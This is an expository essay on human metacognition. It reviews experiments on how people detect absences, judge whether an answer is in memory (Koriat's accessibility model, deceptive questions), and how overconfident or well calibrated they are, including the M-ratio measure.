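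The self-model also seems to have gaps. In *Familiarity and pop-out in visual search*, Wang, Cavanagh and Green (1994) had people look for a mirror-image N among normal Ns, or a mirror-image Z among normal Zs. The mirror-image letter stood out, and each extra letter added only 1 or 2 ms to the time people took to find it. But when it was missing, people took 9 ms longer per extra N and 19 ms longer per extra Z to say so. Mazor interprets this to mean that people do not know an unfamiliar letter would catch their eye, so they keep checking letters when they could stop.

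The effect is modest and comes from only six participants. Going from one letter to six added between 45 and 95 ms in total, or 9 to 19 ms per extra letter. When the same people looked for a *normal* letter among mirror-image ones, a truly difficult search, each extra letter added 29 to 43 ms before they gave up. So they cannot have treated the easy search as equally hard. They may have partly known that the odd letter would stand out, or they may just have been double-checking.

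### Words that were not on the list

Psychologists study John's kind of inference by giving people a list of words to learn, then showing them old and new words and asking which were on the list. Words that people are good at recognising when old also tend to be words they are good at rejecting when new, a pattern called the mirror effect.

People can say very confidently whether or not their own name was on a list. Brown, Lewis and Monk (1977) argue in *Memorability, Word Frequency and Negative Recognition* that people who have no clear memory of an item consider how memorable it is. On this account, they can confidently reject their own name because they would have remembered seeing it, but they could easily have seen a word like *table* and forgotten it. In three experiments, people rejected memorable items that had not been on the list more confidently than forgettable ones.

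The mirror effect also appears with uncommon and common words, but here the explanation is less secure. Uncommon words are easier to recognise, so people should reject new ones by reasoning that they would have remembered them. But Wixted (1992), in *Subjective Memorability and the Mirror Effect*, found that people consistently expect *common* words to be more memorable, a belief that would reverse the effect if they acted on it.

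Alternatively, people may simply go by how familiar a word feels. A new uncommon word feels less familiar than a new common one, and seeing an uncommon word on a list may increase its familiarity more. This explanation requires no beliefs about memory, but it does not fit all of Wixted's results. Wixted also used words so rare that students mostly did not know what they meant. These should have felt the least familiar when new, but when students had to choose which of two words had been on the list, and neither had, they picked the very rare word over an ordinary uncommon one about 60% of the time. Wixted suspected that people were also responding to similarities in sound or meaning between the new words and the words on the list.

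Mazor replies that people can use knowledge of their own memory without being able to report it, as in visual search. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a self-model can then explain people's behaviour whether or not it fits their stated beliefs. Any mismatch can be attributed to a part of the self-model that they can't report.

Changing people's beliefs is a better test. In two experiments that Mazor describes, Strack, Förster and Werth (2005) led one group to believe that common words are more memorable and another to believe that uncommon words are. In a later memory test, the first group was more inclined to call common words new, and the second was more inclined to call uncommon words new. In one of the experiments, each group apparently formed its belief from an earlier task, without being told which words were memorable. One group had to recall words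 unaided, which is easier with common words, and the other had to recognise them, which is easier with uncommon words.

These results show that people's beliefs about their memory can change what they judge to be absent from it, but not that such beliefs produce the mirror effect in ordinary circumstances. Probably no single cause explains every mirror effect. Dobbins and Kroll (2005), in *Distinctiveness and the Recognition Mirror Effect*, suggest that only some occur because people adjust their criterion to how distinctive an item is.

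### Pretending not to know

John has to work out what he would remember if he had met the guest. Someone pretending not to know about their own surprise party has to do the reverse, and work out how they would behave if they did not know. *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation* (Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, 2026) used this kind of pretence to study how well people can simulate their own minds.

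In the experiments, 500 people played Battleship, in which players guess where ships are hidden on a grid, and 501 played Hangman, in which they guess a word letter by letter. Everyone played five normal games and five in which they could see the solution throughout but had to play as if they could not. They could earn a bonus for playing like someone who did not know the solution.

The pretenders imitated real players well. Battleship players took about 16 guesses whether or not they were pretending. In Hangman, pretenders made about one more wrong guess than real players, but they made more wrong guesses on the words that real players found harder, with a correlation of 0.97. They also slowed down after a successful guess, as real players do.

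The Battleship grid contained two boats of two squares each and a submarine of three. Real players who had hit both squares of a boat often tried a neighbouring square in case they had found part of the submarine. They did so 52% of the time if the submarine was still afloat and 4% if they had already sunk it. Pretenders could see that the boat was only a boat and had no need to check, but they still did so 22% of the time while the submarine was afloat and 4% afterwards.

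The pretenders' mistakes suggest that they relied on a simplified picture of themselves. In Battleship, they exaggerated the differences in timing between hits and misses. In both experiments, fewer of their games were very lucky or very unlucky than in real play. Some Hangman players also pretended badly when continuing a half-finished game with the clue "a fruit" and the letters _A_A_A. Of those who did not know the answer, 90% guessed B or N, presumably with BANANA in mind. Of the pretenders who knew that it was BANANA, 78% did the same, but only 29% of those who knew that it was PAPAYA did. Many in this last group seem to have realised that they should avoid P, but not that they would have thought of BANANA at once if they hadn't known the answer.

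Other participants who watched replays could not tell pretenders from real players. They were right 51% of the time, while a simple classification algorithm was right 72% of the time for Battleship and 60% for Hangman.

Mazor, Firestone and Phillips cannot rule out that pretenders ignored the solution and then played normally, which would not require a self-model, but they think this unlikely. Ignoring a solution in plain view is hard, and ignoring it imperfectly should have made the pretend games more erratic, not more alike. The main results also held without the 42 people who said they had tried to suppress what they knew.

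The PAPAYA result matters outside games. A parent who concludes "if there were another danger in the house, I would have thought of it" has to predict what would come to mind, and the pretenders were worst at simulating this part of their own thinking.

### Could people manage without a self-model?

The philosopher Anna Farennikova thinks that people can see an absence without having to infer it. In her example, you leave your laptop on a café table and come back to find it gone. You expect to see the laptop, what you see does not match that expectation, and the mismatch is the experience of its absence.

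Mazor accepts that people see absences, since perception itself may depend on unconscious inference, but argues that a mismatch between what you expect and what you see is not enough. If a waiter is standing in front of the table, or you have left your glasses inside, what you see doesn't match what you expected, but you don't conclude that the laptop has gone. The glasses are the better example because poor eyesight is a fact about you, whereas a waiter blocking the view is a fact about the café. A defender of Farennikova could answer that without your glasses you expect to see something blurrier, so there is no clear mismatch. Mazor replies that adjusting your expectations to the state of your eyes already requires a self-model. The two sides then agree about most of what happens and differ over what to call it.

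In 2001, the neuroscientists Gold and Shadlen proposed that the brain could decide whether a dim light is on by checking whether neurons that respond to light are responding more strongly than neurons that respond to darkness. The person would not need to know how sensitive either group is. This may work for light and dark, but Mazor doubts that it works in general, because it would require neurons that respond to the absence of cats, of zebra stripes, and of one's grandmother, and these would fire almost constantly. Some neurons in monkeys and crows do respond to the absence of a stimulus in detection tasks. But these neurons are in higher-order brain areas, so they may reflect the animal's conclusion that nothing is there more than its evidence for that conclusion.

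A third possibility is that people learn when to stop by trial and error. In a model by Chun and Wolfe (1996), searchers inspect fewer items after correctly reporting that a target is absent and more items after missing one. The model fits data from long experiments very well and does not require searchers to have beliefs about attention. It cannot explain why people stop at sensible times on the first trial, so it is at best a partial explanation.

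The first-trial results are not conclusive, though. Adults have searched for red things all their lives, and they might have learned a rule such as "stop early if nothing differs in colour" without having any description of their own attention. Or they might see at a glance that all the dots are blue. Mazor and Fleming answer that to take in a whole display at a glance, the visual system must represent that it would have detected an odd item, even if only as a threshold on the activity of certain neurons. But a threshold does not seem enough for a self-model. A smoke alarm has a threshold too, and its silence is good evidence that there is no smoke, but the alarm contains no model of itself. By Mazor's own definition, a self-model should yield predictions about new situations, and a fixed threshold does not.

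Evidence that people judge absences flexibly is more informative than evidence that they do so efficiently. People seem to allow for momentary lapses of attention, and they judge absences differently after their beliefs about memory change. Both are harder to do with fixed rules. These findings support the view that people use adjustable information about their own abilities, but don't settle whether they keep it all in one model for both vision and memory.

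### Children who say they know

If noticing an absence takes self-knowledge, young children should find it harder than noticing a presence. Mazor cites some evidence that they do. Four-month-old babies look longer when something new is present, but not when something is newly absent. Eight-month-olds are surprised when an object magically disappears, but not when one magically appears. To be surprised by an object's appearance, a baby would need to have noticed that it was not there before.

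Older children have a similar difficulty with gaps in their own knowledge. Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012), in *Escape from Metaignorance*, hid a toy in a box and asked children aged three to seven whether they knew what was inside. Even three-year-olds answered correctly when they had seen the toy go in or had seen no toys at all. In the "partial exposure" version, children saw two toys before one of them was put in the box out of sight. The younger children tended to say they knew which toy was inside, and only those over five reliably said they did not.

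Children who have seen no toys can't think of an answer, and they can report that. In the partial-exposure task, children have seen two toys but not which one went into the box. Both toys come to mind, and a young child may mistake being able to name one for knowing which is inside. An adult who answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia makes a similar mistake, but the child's is more striking because nothing has misled the child. To avoid it, the child has to notice that they would feel just as ready to name a toy if the other one were in the box.

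Children may have some sense of their own ignorance before they can report it. Kim, Paulus, Sodian and Proust (2016), in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, let three- and four-year-olds decide whether to tell another person what was in a box. The children's decisions reflected their own ignorance fairly accurately, and their gestures of uncertainty varied with how much they had been able to see. But when asked outright whether they knew, they tended to claim more knowledge than they had.

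## How do people sense whether an answer is in their memory?

People asked for the telephone number of the largest bakery in Ulaanbaatar say almost immediately that they don't know it. In *Knowing Not* (1976), Kolers and Palef reported that people were often quicker to say they didn't know something than to say they did. If people had to search their whole memory before saying "I don't know", that answer should be the slower one, because a successful search can stop as soon as it finds something.

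In *Decisions about Ignorance* (1981), Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed a two-stage model of how people decide that they don't know something. People first check whether they know anything relevant to the question. If they find nothing, they immediately say "don't know." If they find something, they check whether it answers the question before responding. Relevant but unhelpful facts should therefore slow down a "don't know" answer, and Glucksberg and McCloskey found that they do. For example, someone who has never heard of an actor can immediately say they don't know where she went to school, while a fan who doesn't know either has to think back over her interviews first.

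Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, extended the idea to stories. They asked readers about things that a story explicitly described as unknown and things that it never mentioned. In certain conditions, readers were slower to answer the first kind of question, even though they had read the correct response. How fast they said "don't know" about the unmentioned things depended on how familiar the question was, which suggests that people take a quick first look at the question before they search for an answer.

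### A monitor or an inference?

Hart proposed a simpler explanation, that people inspect their memory directly, using an internal monitor that detects whether an item is there without retrieving it. He thought such a monitor would be useful because, if the item is not there, the system "will not continue to expend useless effort and time at retrieval" (quoted in Koriat, 1993, *How Do We Know That We Know?*). Similarly, when a computer looks up a file name in a directory and the name is not listed, it reports "File not found" without opening any files.

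A monitor would also explain the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person cannot produce a word but feels sure that they know it and that it is about to come. William James wrote of the gap left by a forgotten name that "a sort of wraith of the name is in it" (quoted in Koriat, 1998, *Illusions of Knowing*). Brown and McNeill (1966) found that people in this state could often guess the word's first letter, its number of syllables and where the stress fell, so they seemed to have partial access to the word itself.

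The alternative is that people infer that an answer is in memory from cues such as how familiar the question feels or what comes to mind as they search. This inference may or may not be deliberate. If you are asked how wide the Nile is at its widest point, you can estimate your chances of picking the right figure from a list, but you are unlikely to feel that the figure is on the tip of your tongue. Koriat would call this estimate a judgment of knowing. In his view, the feeling of knowing comes from an inference that is faster and harder to put into words, which is why it does not seem like an inference.

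Koriat (1994), in *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge*, illustrates the dispute with a day he spent at a conference trying to remember who had written a certain book on thinking. He recalled a bluish Penguin paperback and felt quite sure that the author's name contained a W and an N, and perhaps an S. A friend suggested Wason. Koriat saw immediately that this was the wrong name, and also that it was where his letters had come from. He put the letters aside, and after a while he remembered McKellar, which contains none of them. (McKellar's book, he later discovered, was not a Penguin either. The blue Penguin on his shelf was by Thomson.)

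Throughout the day Koriat felt strongly that he knew the name, and he did know it. On Hart's account, his monitor was detecting "McKellar" all along, even though he kept retrieving pieces of "Wason". On the other account, those pieces produced the feeling. One anecdote can't show which account is right, but experiments can if they separate what is in a person's memory from what comes to mind.

Hart's usual procedure made that difficult. Suppose an experimenter asks for the principality between France and Spain, and one participant says "Andorra" while another says "Liechtenstein". The experimenter would move on after "Andorra", but would ask the participant who said "Liechtenstein" how likely they were to recognise the correct answer. Asking this assumes that a monitor might be detecting "Andorra" in the memory of someone who has just said "Liechtenstein". It also tells the participant that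 their answer was wrong. Koriat, in his experiments with letters and general-knowledge questions, asked for a judgment every time, whether the answer was right, wrong or missing.

### How familiar is the question?

Instead of a monitor, people could rely on cue familiarity, which is how familiar the question itself feels, apart from whether they know the answer. In 1987, the psychologist Lynne Reder reported that people could judge whether they would be able to answer a question faster than they could answer it, so they were evidently not retrieving the answer first. She also had people judge how frequent various words were, and then used some of those words in general-knowledge questions. Having seen the words made people more inclined to think they knew the answers, but no more likely to recall or recognise the answers.

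Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, describe an experiment by Reder and Ritter (1992). Participants saw arithmetic problems and had to decide very quickly whether they already knew the answer or would have to work it out. After seeing 25 + 39, they were more likely to claim that they knew 25 + 46, or even 25 × 39, although they had not seen either problem in the experiment. The answer to 25 + 39 is 64, which doesn't help in finding 25 × 39. This suggests that participants were responding to the familiar numbers rather than detecting the answer in memory.

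Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992) found that seeing words from the question in advance strengthened people's feeling of knowing an answer they had failed to recall, while seeing the answer in advance generally did not. Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) found the same pattern when people learned two lists of word pairs. Repeating the first word of each pair across the lists raised their feeling of knowing, but repeating the second word did not. If the feeling came from detecting the stored answer, the results should have been the opposite.

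The evidence has two weaknesses. In some studies, seeing the answer did strengthen the feeling of knowing, apparently when it also made the answer easier to remember. In one of the experiments by Metcalfe and colleagues, repeating the first words led people to produce more answers, both right and wrong, so the repetition may have strengthened the feeling of knowing by bringing more answers to mind, not only by making the words familiar.

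### Counting what comes to mind

Koriat's accessibility model, from 1993, makes what comes to mind the main source of the feeling. It works as follows:

1. A question sets off a search, which turns up clues: a few letters, the sound of a name, a related fact, an occasion when the subject came up.
2. People have no direct way to tell the right clues from the wrong ones.
3. They therefore go by accessibility, which is how many clues come to mind and how easily.
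4. The more accessible the clues, the stronger the feeling of knowing, and the more reason people have to keep searching.

The reasoning behind the third step is, in Koriat's words, "If nothing comes to mind now, nothing will come to mind tomorrow."

To test the model, Koriat needed to count people's clues, including the wrong ones. He showed 30 students at the University of Haifa strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, each for one second. After each string, the students spent 18 seconds naming the colours of words on a screen, then reported as many of the letters as they could, in any order. They earned a point for each correct letter, but a single wrong letter reduced their score for the string to zero, which gave them a reason not to guess. They then estimated their chance of recognising the string among eight alternatives, and tried to pick it out.

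| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average estimated chance of recognising the string | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

(The top row comes from only ten students, because the others always reported something.)

When Koriat compared reports with the same number of right letters, the feeling of knowing was stronger for those with more wrong letters in 19 of 20 comparisons, but recognition was worse in 15 of them. In two cases, students reported the entire *previous* string, getting every letter wrong. Their estimates averaged 90%, about as high as those of students who had reported the right string perfectly.

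Wrong letters raised students' estimates slightly less than right ones did. When students reported three letters, their estimates averaged 65% if all three were right and 55% if they were not. So the students had some idea of which letters to trust, and Koriat thinks they got it from how easily the letters came. In a second experiment, with five-letter strings, students started their reports sooner when the letters were right. They also had a stronger feeling of knowing after quick reports than after slow ones, even when the number of letters was the same.

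A third experiment used meanings instead of letters. Twenty-four students learned the Hebrew translations of made-up "Somali" words. When they couldn't recall a translation, they could say whether it meant something good or something bad, or decline to say. Their estimated chance of recognising the translation averaged 50% when they judged this correctly, 47% when they judged it wrongly, and 35% when they declined. Here wrong clues did seem to raise estimates about as much as right ones. But the estimates hardly predicted recognition. Students recognised 61% of the words they felt surer about and 57% of the others. The experiment therefore supports Koriat's account of where the feeling comes from but can't explain why the feeling is usually accurate.

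In the first experiment, the feeling of knowing predicted recognition fairly accurately, with an average gamma of 0.55. But the number of letters a student had reported, right or wrong, predicted recognition just as well, with a gamma of 0.58. In the second experiment, the gammas were 0.47 for the feeling of knowing and 0.56 for the number of letters. If the students had been consulting a monitor, one would expect their feelings to contain some useful information that the letters they reported did not.

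Wrong letters also raised the feeling, even though many of them had nothing to do with the string in question. In the first experiment, 57% of the wrong letters had appeared in the previous string. A defender of the monitor could argue that the two measures agree because both reflect the strength of the same memory, but that would explain only the effect of the right letters.

People have some private information about their own memories. Nelson and Narens had one person watch another try to answer questions, then predict which answers that person would recognise. The observers, who could see the other person's face and hesitations, predicted better than chance, but not as well as the people they were watching predicted for themselves. Koriat argues that the private information consists of clues that an observer cannot see unless the person reports them.

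The feeling that an answer is in memory depends little on whether the clues that come to mind are right, but it is still useful because most of them are. In both letter experiments, 89% of the letters that students reported were correct.

If people follow the rule "if an answer comes to mind, I know it", the rule's reliability depends on what proportion of those answers are right, not on how many questions they can answer. Suppose a student faces 100 questions, an answer comes to mind for 30 of them, and 27 of the 30 are right. The rule is then correct for nine in ten of those answers, even though the student's memory is poor. If only 3 of the 30 were right, the rule would mislead the student 27 times, and answering could still feel the same.

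This also means that people with better memories may be better at monitoring them, without any separate talent for it. In the first letter experiment, the 16 students who recognised more strings had an average gamma of 0.67, compared with 0.40 for the other 14. In the second, Koriat tried to weaken memory by making each student wait ten seconds longer before recalling half of the strings. The result was inconclusive because the longer wait did not affect how many strings they recognised, so there was little reason for their monitoring to suffer.

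### Familiarity first, then search

Cue familiarity and accessibility could both contribute to the feeling of knowing, at different times. Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose that people first respond to how familiar the question is. If it feels unfamiliar, they may say "don't know" without searching. If it feels familiar enough, they search their memory, and the clues they find strengthen the feeling further. Finally, they may consider what the clues mean and whether they are consistent. The early part of this sequence resembles Glucksberg and McCloskey's two stages, with familiarity as the basis for the first.

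To test the proposal, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote questions in sets of four. In one set, they asked who composed the music for *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, and asked the same two questions about *The Legend of Joseph*. *Swan Lake* is much more familiar than *The Legend of Joseph*. Most people can also think of far more composers than choreographers, so a search for a composer should turn up more candidates. Under the accessibility model, these extra candidates should strengthen your feeling of knowing, but only if the ballet is familiar enough to make you search. By ordinary logic, they should instead make you less confident of finding the right one, because you have more to choose from.

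Forty students tried to answer the questions and estimated their chances of picking each correct answer from four options. Having many candidate answers raised the estimates by about 12 percentage points when the subject was familiar, like *Swan Lake*, but by only about 2 when it was unfamiliar. The questions were so hard that the students barely beat chance on the recognition test (28%, where guessing would give 25%). The pattern also held in the eight sets of questions for which nobody recalled a correct answer, so it is hard to see what a monitor could have been detecting.

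The evidence for the *order* of the two steps was weaker. In a second experiment, 60 students decided for each question whether their later answer would count towards a bonus, at the risk of losing a point if it was wrong. Half decided as soon as they had read the question, and half after ten seconds. Koriat and Levy-Sadot predicted that the quick decisions would depend almost entirely on familiarity, because there was no time to search. But the students who decided quickly, in about two seconds, also accepted more of the questions with many candidates (48%) than of those with few (35%). The combined pattern from the first experiment appeared clearly in the delayed group and not in the quick one, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A third experiment, with still faster decisions, again found an effect of the number of candidates.

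Koriat and Levy-Sadot suggest that just reading a question about composers brings some associations to mind before any deliberate search. This explanation is plausible, but they added it after seeing the results, and it makes the two steps harder to tell apart. An earlier study by Schwartz and Smith, which used the names of imaginary animals, found an interaction in the opposite direction. Additional information made tip-of-the-tongue states more common only when the cue was *unfamiliar*. The evidence that both cues matter is therefore much better than the evidence about when each takes effect.

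More recent theory has kept both cues. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, write that researchers largely abandoned direct-access models in the 1990s, but they still list the familiarity of the question and the accessibility of partial information among the things that determine the feeling of knowing. To explain how such cues become a feeling, they draw on predictive processing, a theory on which the brain continually predicts its sensory input and corrects the predictions that fail. They suggest that changes in the body indicate how quickly a mental process is likely to reduce prediction errors, and that expecting a quick reduction feels pleasant. In one experiment they cite, a vibration under the seat, too faint to notice, made participants more likely to say they had seen an item before, whether or not they had. That experiment tested recognition, though, and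 bodily signals have not yet been shown to do the same for answers that people cannot recall.

### Deceptive questions

If the feeling of knowing is accurate because most clues are right, it should fail on questions for which most clues are wrong. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) looked for such questions by giving 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions, many of them chosen because they were likely to attract wrong answers. The students answered if they could, estimated their chance of recognising the correct answer among four options, and then took the recognition test.

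Most of the answers that students gave were right for 52 of the questions and wrong for 37, the deceptive ones. The other six were evenly split. Even a hard question could be in the first group. Only six students offered an original surname for Bob Dylan, but all six said Zimmerman. The question about the first Roman emperor was deceptive, because fourteen students named one and none of them said Augustus.

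| | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, all responses | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| Gamma, only when the student had no answer | 0.50 | −0.05 |

On the deceptive questions, the feeling of knowing was a poor guide. When it was strong, students put their chances of being right at 94% on average but were right only 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. More strikingly, the second row of the table shows that some students' wrong answers predicted the mistaken feelings of others who had not been able to answer at all. Presumably the same misleading clues had come to mind for these others without producing an answer.

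Koriat had expected the feeling to be misleading on deceptive questions, not just useless. He suggested that the first experiment hadn't shown this because a few people have many clues from really knowing the subject, like someone who has lived in Canberra and is asked for the capital of Australia. In a second experiment, he asked students for quick judgments before they had time to search their memory, then gave them only two answers to choose from. This time, the more strongly students felt that they knew the answer to a deceptive question, the less likely they were to choose the right one (a correlation of −0.18, compared with 0.31 for ordinary questions).

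One of the deceptive questions was which US state Yale University is in. Of the Israeli students in the first experiment, 42% gave an answer. They named nine different states, but nobody named Connecticut, the correct one. Those who gave no answer still put their chances of recognising the right one at 45%, but only 8% did, which is worse than if they had chosen at random. Koriat asked another group of students the same question about the College of William and Mary, which is in Virginia. Nobody offered an answer, and they correctly felt that they did not know. The same fifty states were possible answers to both questions, but only Yale was familiar enough to start people thinking about them.

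On some deceptive questions, many people share the same false belief, as with Sydney. For example, everyone who gave a wrong capital for Uganda said Entebbe. But Koriat reports that about half of the deceptive questions attracted four or more different wrong answers. Many of the students who felt that they could place Yale had no fixed belief about where it was. They were mistaken about their own memory, which they thought contained the answer.

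Whether a question is deceptive depends on who answers it. Students in Connecticut, for example, would presumably answer the Yale question correctly. Koriat also sought out deceptive questions, so the proportion in his set (37 of 95) doesn't show how often people meet them in everyday life.

Similar names and near-synonyms are a common source of misleading clues. In 1977, Koriat and Lieblich found that people had a stronger feeling of knowing when a definition roughly fitted several words, even if they eventually found the right one. In a 1985 study by Brown and Bradley, people who had seen the names of other cities in a US state became more confident that they would recognise its capital. Koriat thinks tip-of-the-tongue states are so frustrating partly because similar words make the one you want harder to retrieve while making you surer that it is about to come.

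People can often correct for a misleading influence if they know where it came from. In an experiment by Jacoby and Whitehouse, flashing a word just before a memory test gave people the illusion of remembering it if they had not noticed the flash. Those who had noticed it became *less* likely to say that they remembered the word. This correction is hard to make in time with the feeling of knowing, because you cannot check whether a letter belongs to the answer until you have the answer. Koriat did not discover that his W and N came from Wason until his friend said the name.

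People sometimes make the opposite mistake and feel that they don't know something that is in their memory. This is likely when a question brings little to mind at first and the answer then comes suddenly, perhaps because the person has thought of another way to ask it. The letter experiments may also show this. Students who could report only one letter of a four-letter string gave themselves a 21% chance of recognising the string, but they recognised 53% of these strings. With one letter of a five-letter string, the figures were 14% and 32%.

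A mistaken feeling of knowing gives people a reason to keep searching, and they may find out that they were wrong. People who mistakenly feel that they don't know an answer are more likely to give up. In the experiments, these people could recognise the answer when they then saw it among several others, but outside the laboratory they may go on believing that they never knew it.

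## How accurate are people about what they do not know?

Koriat deliberately picked deceptive questions, so they can't show how often people are wrong about what they know. Calibration studies come closer to measuring this. In a typical study, people answer a long list of questions and estimate how likely each answer is to be right, and the researchers compare those estimates with how often the answers were right.

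### When people say they are certain

If people judge their own knowledge accurately, the answers they are certain of should always be right. When such an answer is wrong, the error is an unknown unknown. In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people were wrong too often when they were certain of their answers to general-knowledge questions, even though they were willing to bet money on those answers. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarize the error rate as about 20%, while Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, summarize it as around 10%.

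People do much worse when they have to give a range. Suppose you must name two figures for the length of the Nile so that you are 98% sure the true length lies between them. If you are well calibrated, the true value will fall outside your range on 2 such questions in 100. In a 1969 study, the decision theorists Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa found that it fell outside on more than 40 in 100. The ranges people were 50% sure of were also too narrow. Half of the true values should have fallen outside them, but "twice as many fell outside as inside", as Alpert and Raiffa report in a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025).

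If people's errors follow a bell curve, those 50% ranges were about two-thirds as wide as they should have been, and the 98% ranges only about a third as wide. So people seem to underestimate their ignorance most when they try to give a range that almost certainly contains the answer. Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence overprecision. Hu and Simmons (2023) note that it can lead people not to plan for disasters they wrongly consider impossible.

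Confidence also depends too little on difficulty. In another study from 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found the hard–easy effect: people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. *Individual differences in overconfidence* (Binnendyk and Pennycook, 2024) gives examples from outside the laboratory: people underestimate their very high chances of surviving influenza and overestimate the very low risk of injury in a terrorist attack.

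Some people are well calibrated. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips's review, *Calibration of Probabilities*, singles out weather forecasters, who usually have years of practice at stating probabilities. Forecasters also find out the next day whether it rained. Doctors often don't find out whether they were right. According to Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis may never learn of it, because the patient may recover anyway, go to another clinic or die. In the studies they review, doctors' ratings of their own skills predicted their performance only weakly to moderately, and when doctors were miscalibrated, they were often overconfident.

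### How much of this is random error?

Some apparent overconfidence arises even if people don't tend to overrate themselves. Suppose Joan, from the invented quiz, answers four sets of 100 new questions. Her chance of getting each question right is 20% in the first set, 40% in the second, 60% in the third and 80% in the fourth. Her estimates of these chances are correct on average but a little erratic. She states the exact figure half the time, a figure 20 points too high a quarter of the time, and a figure 20 points too low a quarter of the time.

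| Joan's stated confidence | Number of answers | Number right | Percentage right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 80% | 75 | 55 | 73% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 20% | 75 | 20 | 27% |
| 0% | 25 | 5 | 20% |

Joan's average confidence is 50%, and half of her answers are right, so overall she is neither over- nor underconfident. Yet she is wrong about 20% of the answers she is certain of. None of her answers had a 100% chance of being right, so when she said 100%, she was overestimating an 80% chance. At the bottom of the table she underestimates her chances instead, so she looks underconfident.

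The psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu pointed out in 1994 that the same judgments can look overconfident or underconfident depending on how a researcher groups them. Suppose Joan's confidence is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but right on average. If we could pick out the 100 answers that had an 80% chance of being right, her average confidence in them would be 80%. Researchers can't see those chances, so they usually group answers by stated confidence. Answers in which Joan was too confident then tend to end up in the high-confidence groups, which makes her look overconfident there.

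Random error can also produce a hard–easy effect. If each question offers two answers, nobody has a reason to state less than 50% confidence. Any error in stated confidence must then be upwards for someone who is guessing and downwards for someone who knows every answer, so people will look overconfident on a hard quiz and underconfident on an easy one. Luck adds to the effect, because a run of unlucky guesses lowers the score, which makes both the quiz look harder and the person look more overconfident. When researchers allowed for both problems, the hard–easy effect on two-choice questions almost disappeared.

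The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people appear. Quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, and those questions mislead people. In 1994 the psychologist Peter Juslin compared questions that people had selected for a quiz with questions he drew at random from the same subject. People were overconfident on the selected questions and fairly well calibrated on the random ones.

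Overprecision holds up better. Suppose that half of people's 98% ranges are half as wide as they should be and the rest are one and a half times as wide, so that the average width is right. On the bell-curve assumption, these ranges would miss about 12% of the true values. That is six times too many, but nowhere near 40%. In a 1999 study by Joshua Klayman and colleagues, people were only slightly overconfident when they chose between two answers, while their 90% ranges contained the true value less than half of the time. So it makes little sense to ask how overconfident people are without saying what they had to do. (One likely cause of narrow ranges is that people overlook evidence against their first idea, a subject for the next section.)

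Whether Joan's mistaken certainty comes from vanity or random error makes little practical difference. Either way, she will not look up the 25 answers she is certain of, and 5 of them are wrong.

### Separating insight from skill

Resolution is also hard to measure, because gamma and similar statistics rise when the task gets easier, even if people's insight into their own performance stays the same.

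Suppose two people each judge which of two faint patterns is on a screen. Both say they are sure whenever the evidence for their choice passes the same fixed level, and neither loses any information between choosing and deciding whether they are sure. The only difference is that the second person has sharper eyes. In signal detection theory, *d*′ measures this sharpness as the distance between the typical evidence from each pattern. The first person has a *d*′ of 1 and the second a *d*′ of 2.

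| | *d*′ = 1 | *d*′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that are right | 69% | 84% |
| "Sure" when right | 45% | 59% |
| "Sure" when wrong | 22% | 14% |
| Gamma | 0.49 | 0.80 |

The second person has a much higher gamma because they see better, not because they know their own mind better. They make mistakes when the evidence is weak, so they are rarely sure of their wrong answers. Fleming and Lau quote Thomas Nelson, who said in 1984 that a measure of the feeling of knowing should have no built-in relation to how much people recognise.

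People can be more accurate when they are less confident. Rahnev (2026) describes a 1981 experiment in which Endel Tulving showed people a series of pictures, then asked them which of two pictures they had seen. When the wrong picture closely resembled the right one, people were more accurate but less confident than when it resembled another picture from the series. Presumably the similarity between the two pictures made the choice feel harder than it was.

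In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a way to take skill out of the measure. Their method starts from a person's confidence ratings and works backwards. It asks how sharp an ideal self-observer's eyes would have to be for their ratings to separate right from wrong choices as well as this person's do. The answer is called meta-*d*′, and dividing it by the person's actual *d*′ gives their metacognitive efficiency, or M-ratio:

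M-ratio = meta-*d*′ / *d*′

Both people in the example have an M-ratio of 1, because their confidence uses all the information that went into their choices. Someone with a *d*′ of 2 and a meta-*d*′ of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 0.75. Their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as the confidence of an ideal self-observer with a *d*′ of 1.5.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures, including gamma and the M-ratio, on existing data from more than a thousand people. All 17 fell, as they should, when he altered a few ratings to make them less informative. Gamma rose by almost three standard deviations between hard and easy conditions, while the M-ratio fell by 0.18, so the M-ratio slightly overcorrects for difficulty. It also rose by 0.27 when he recoded the ratings to make people look more confident.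 Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, had already found that the M-ratio depended somewhat on skill, though much less than the main alternative, which subtracts *d*′ instead of dividing by it.

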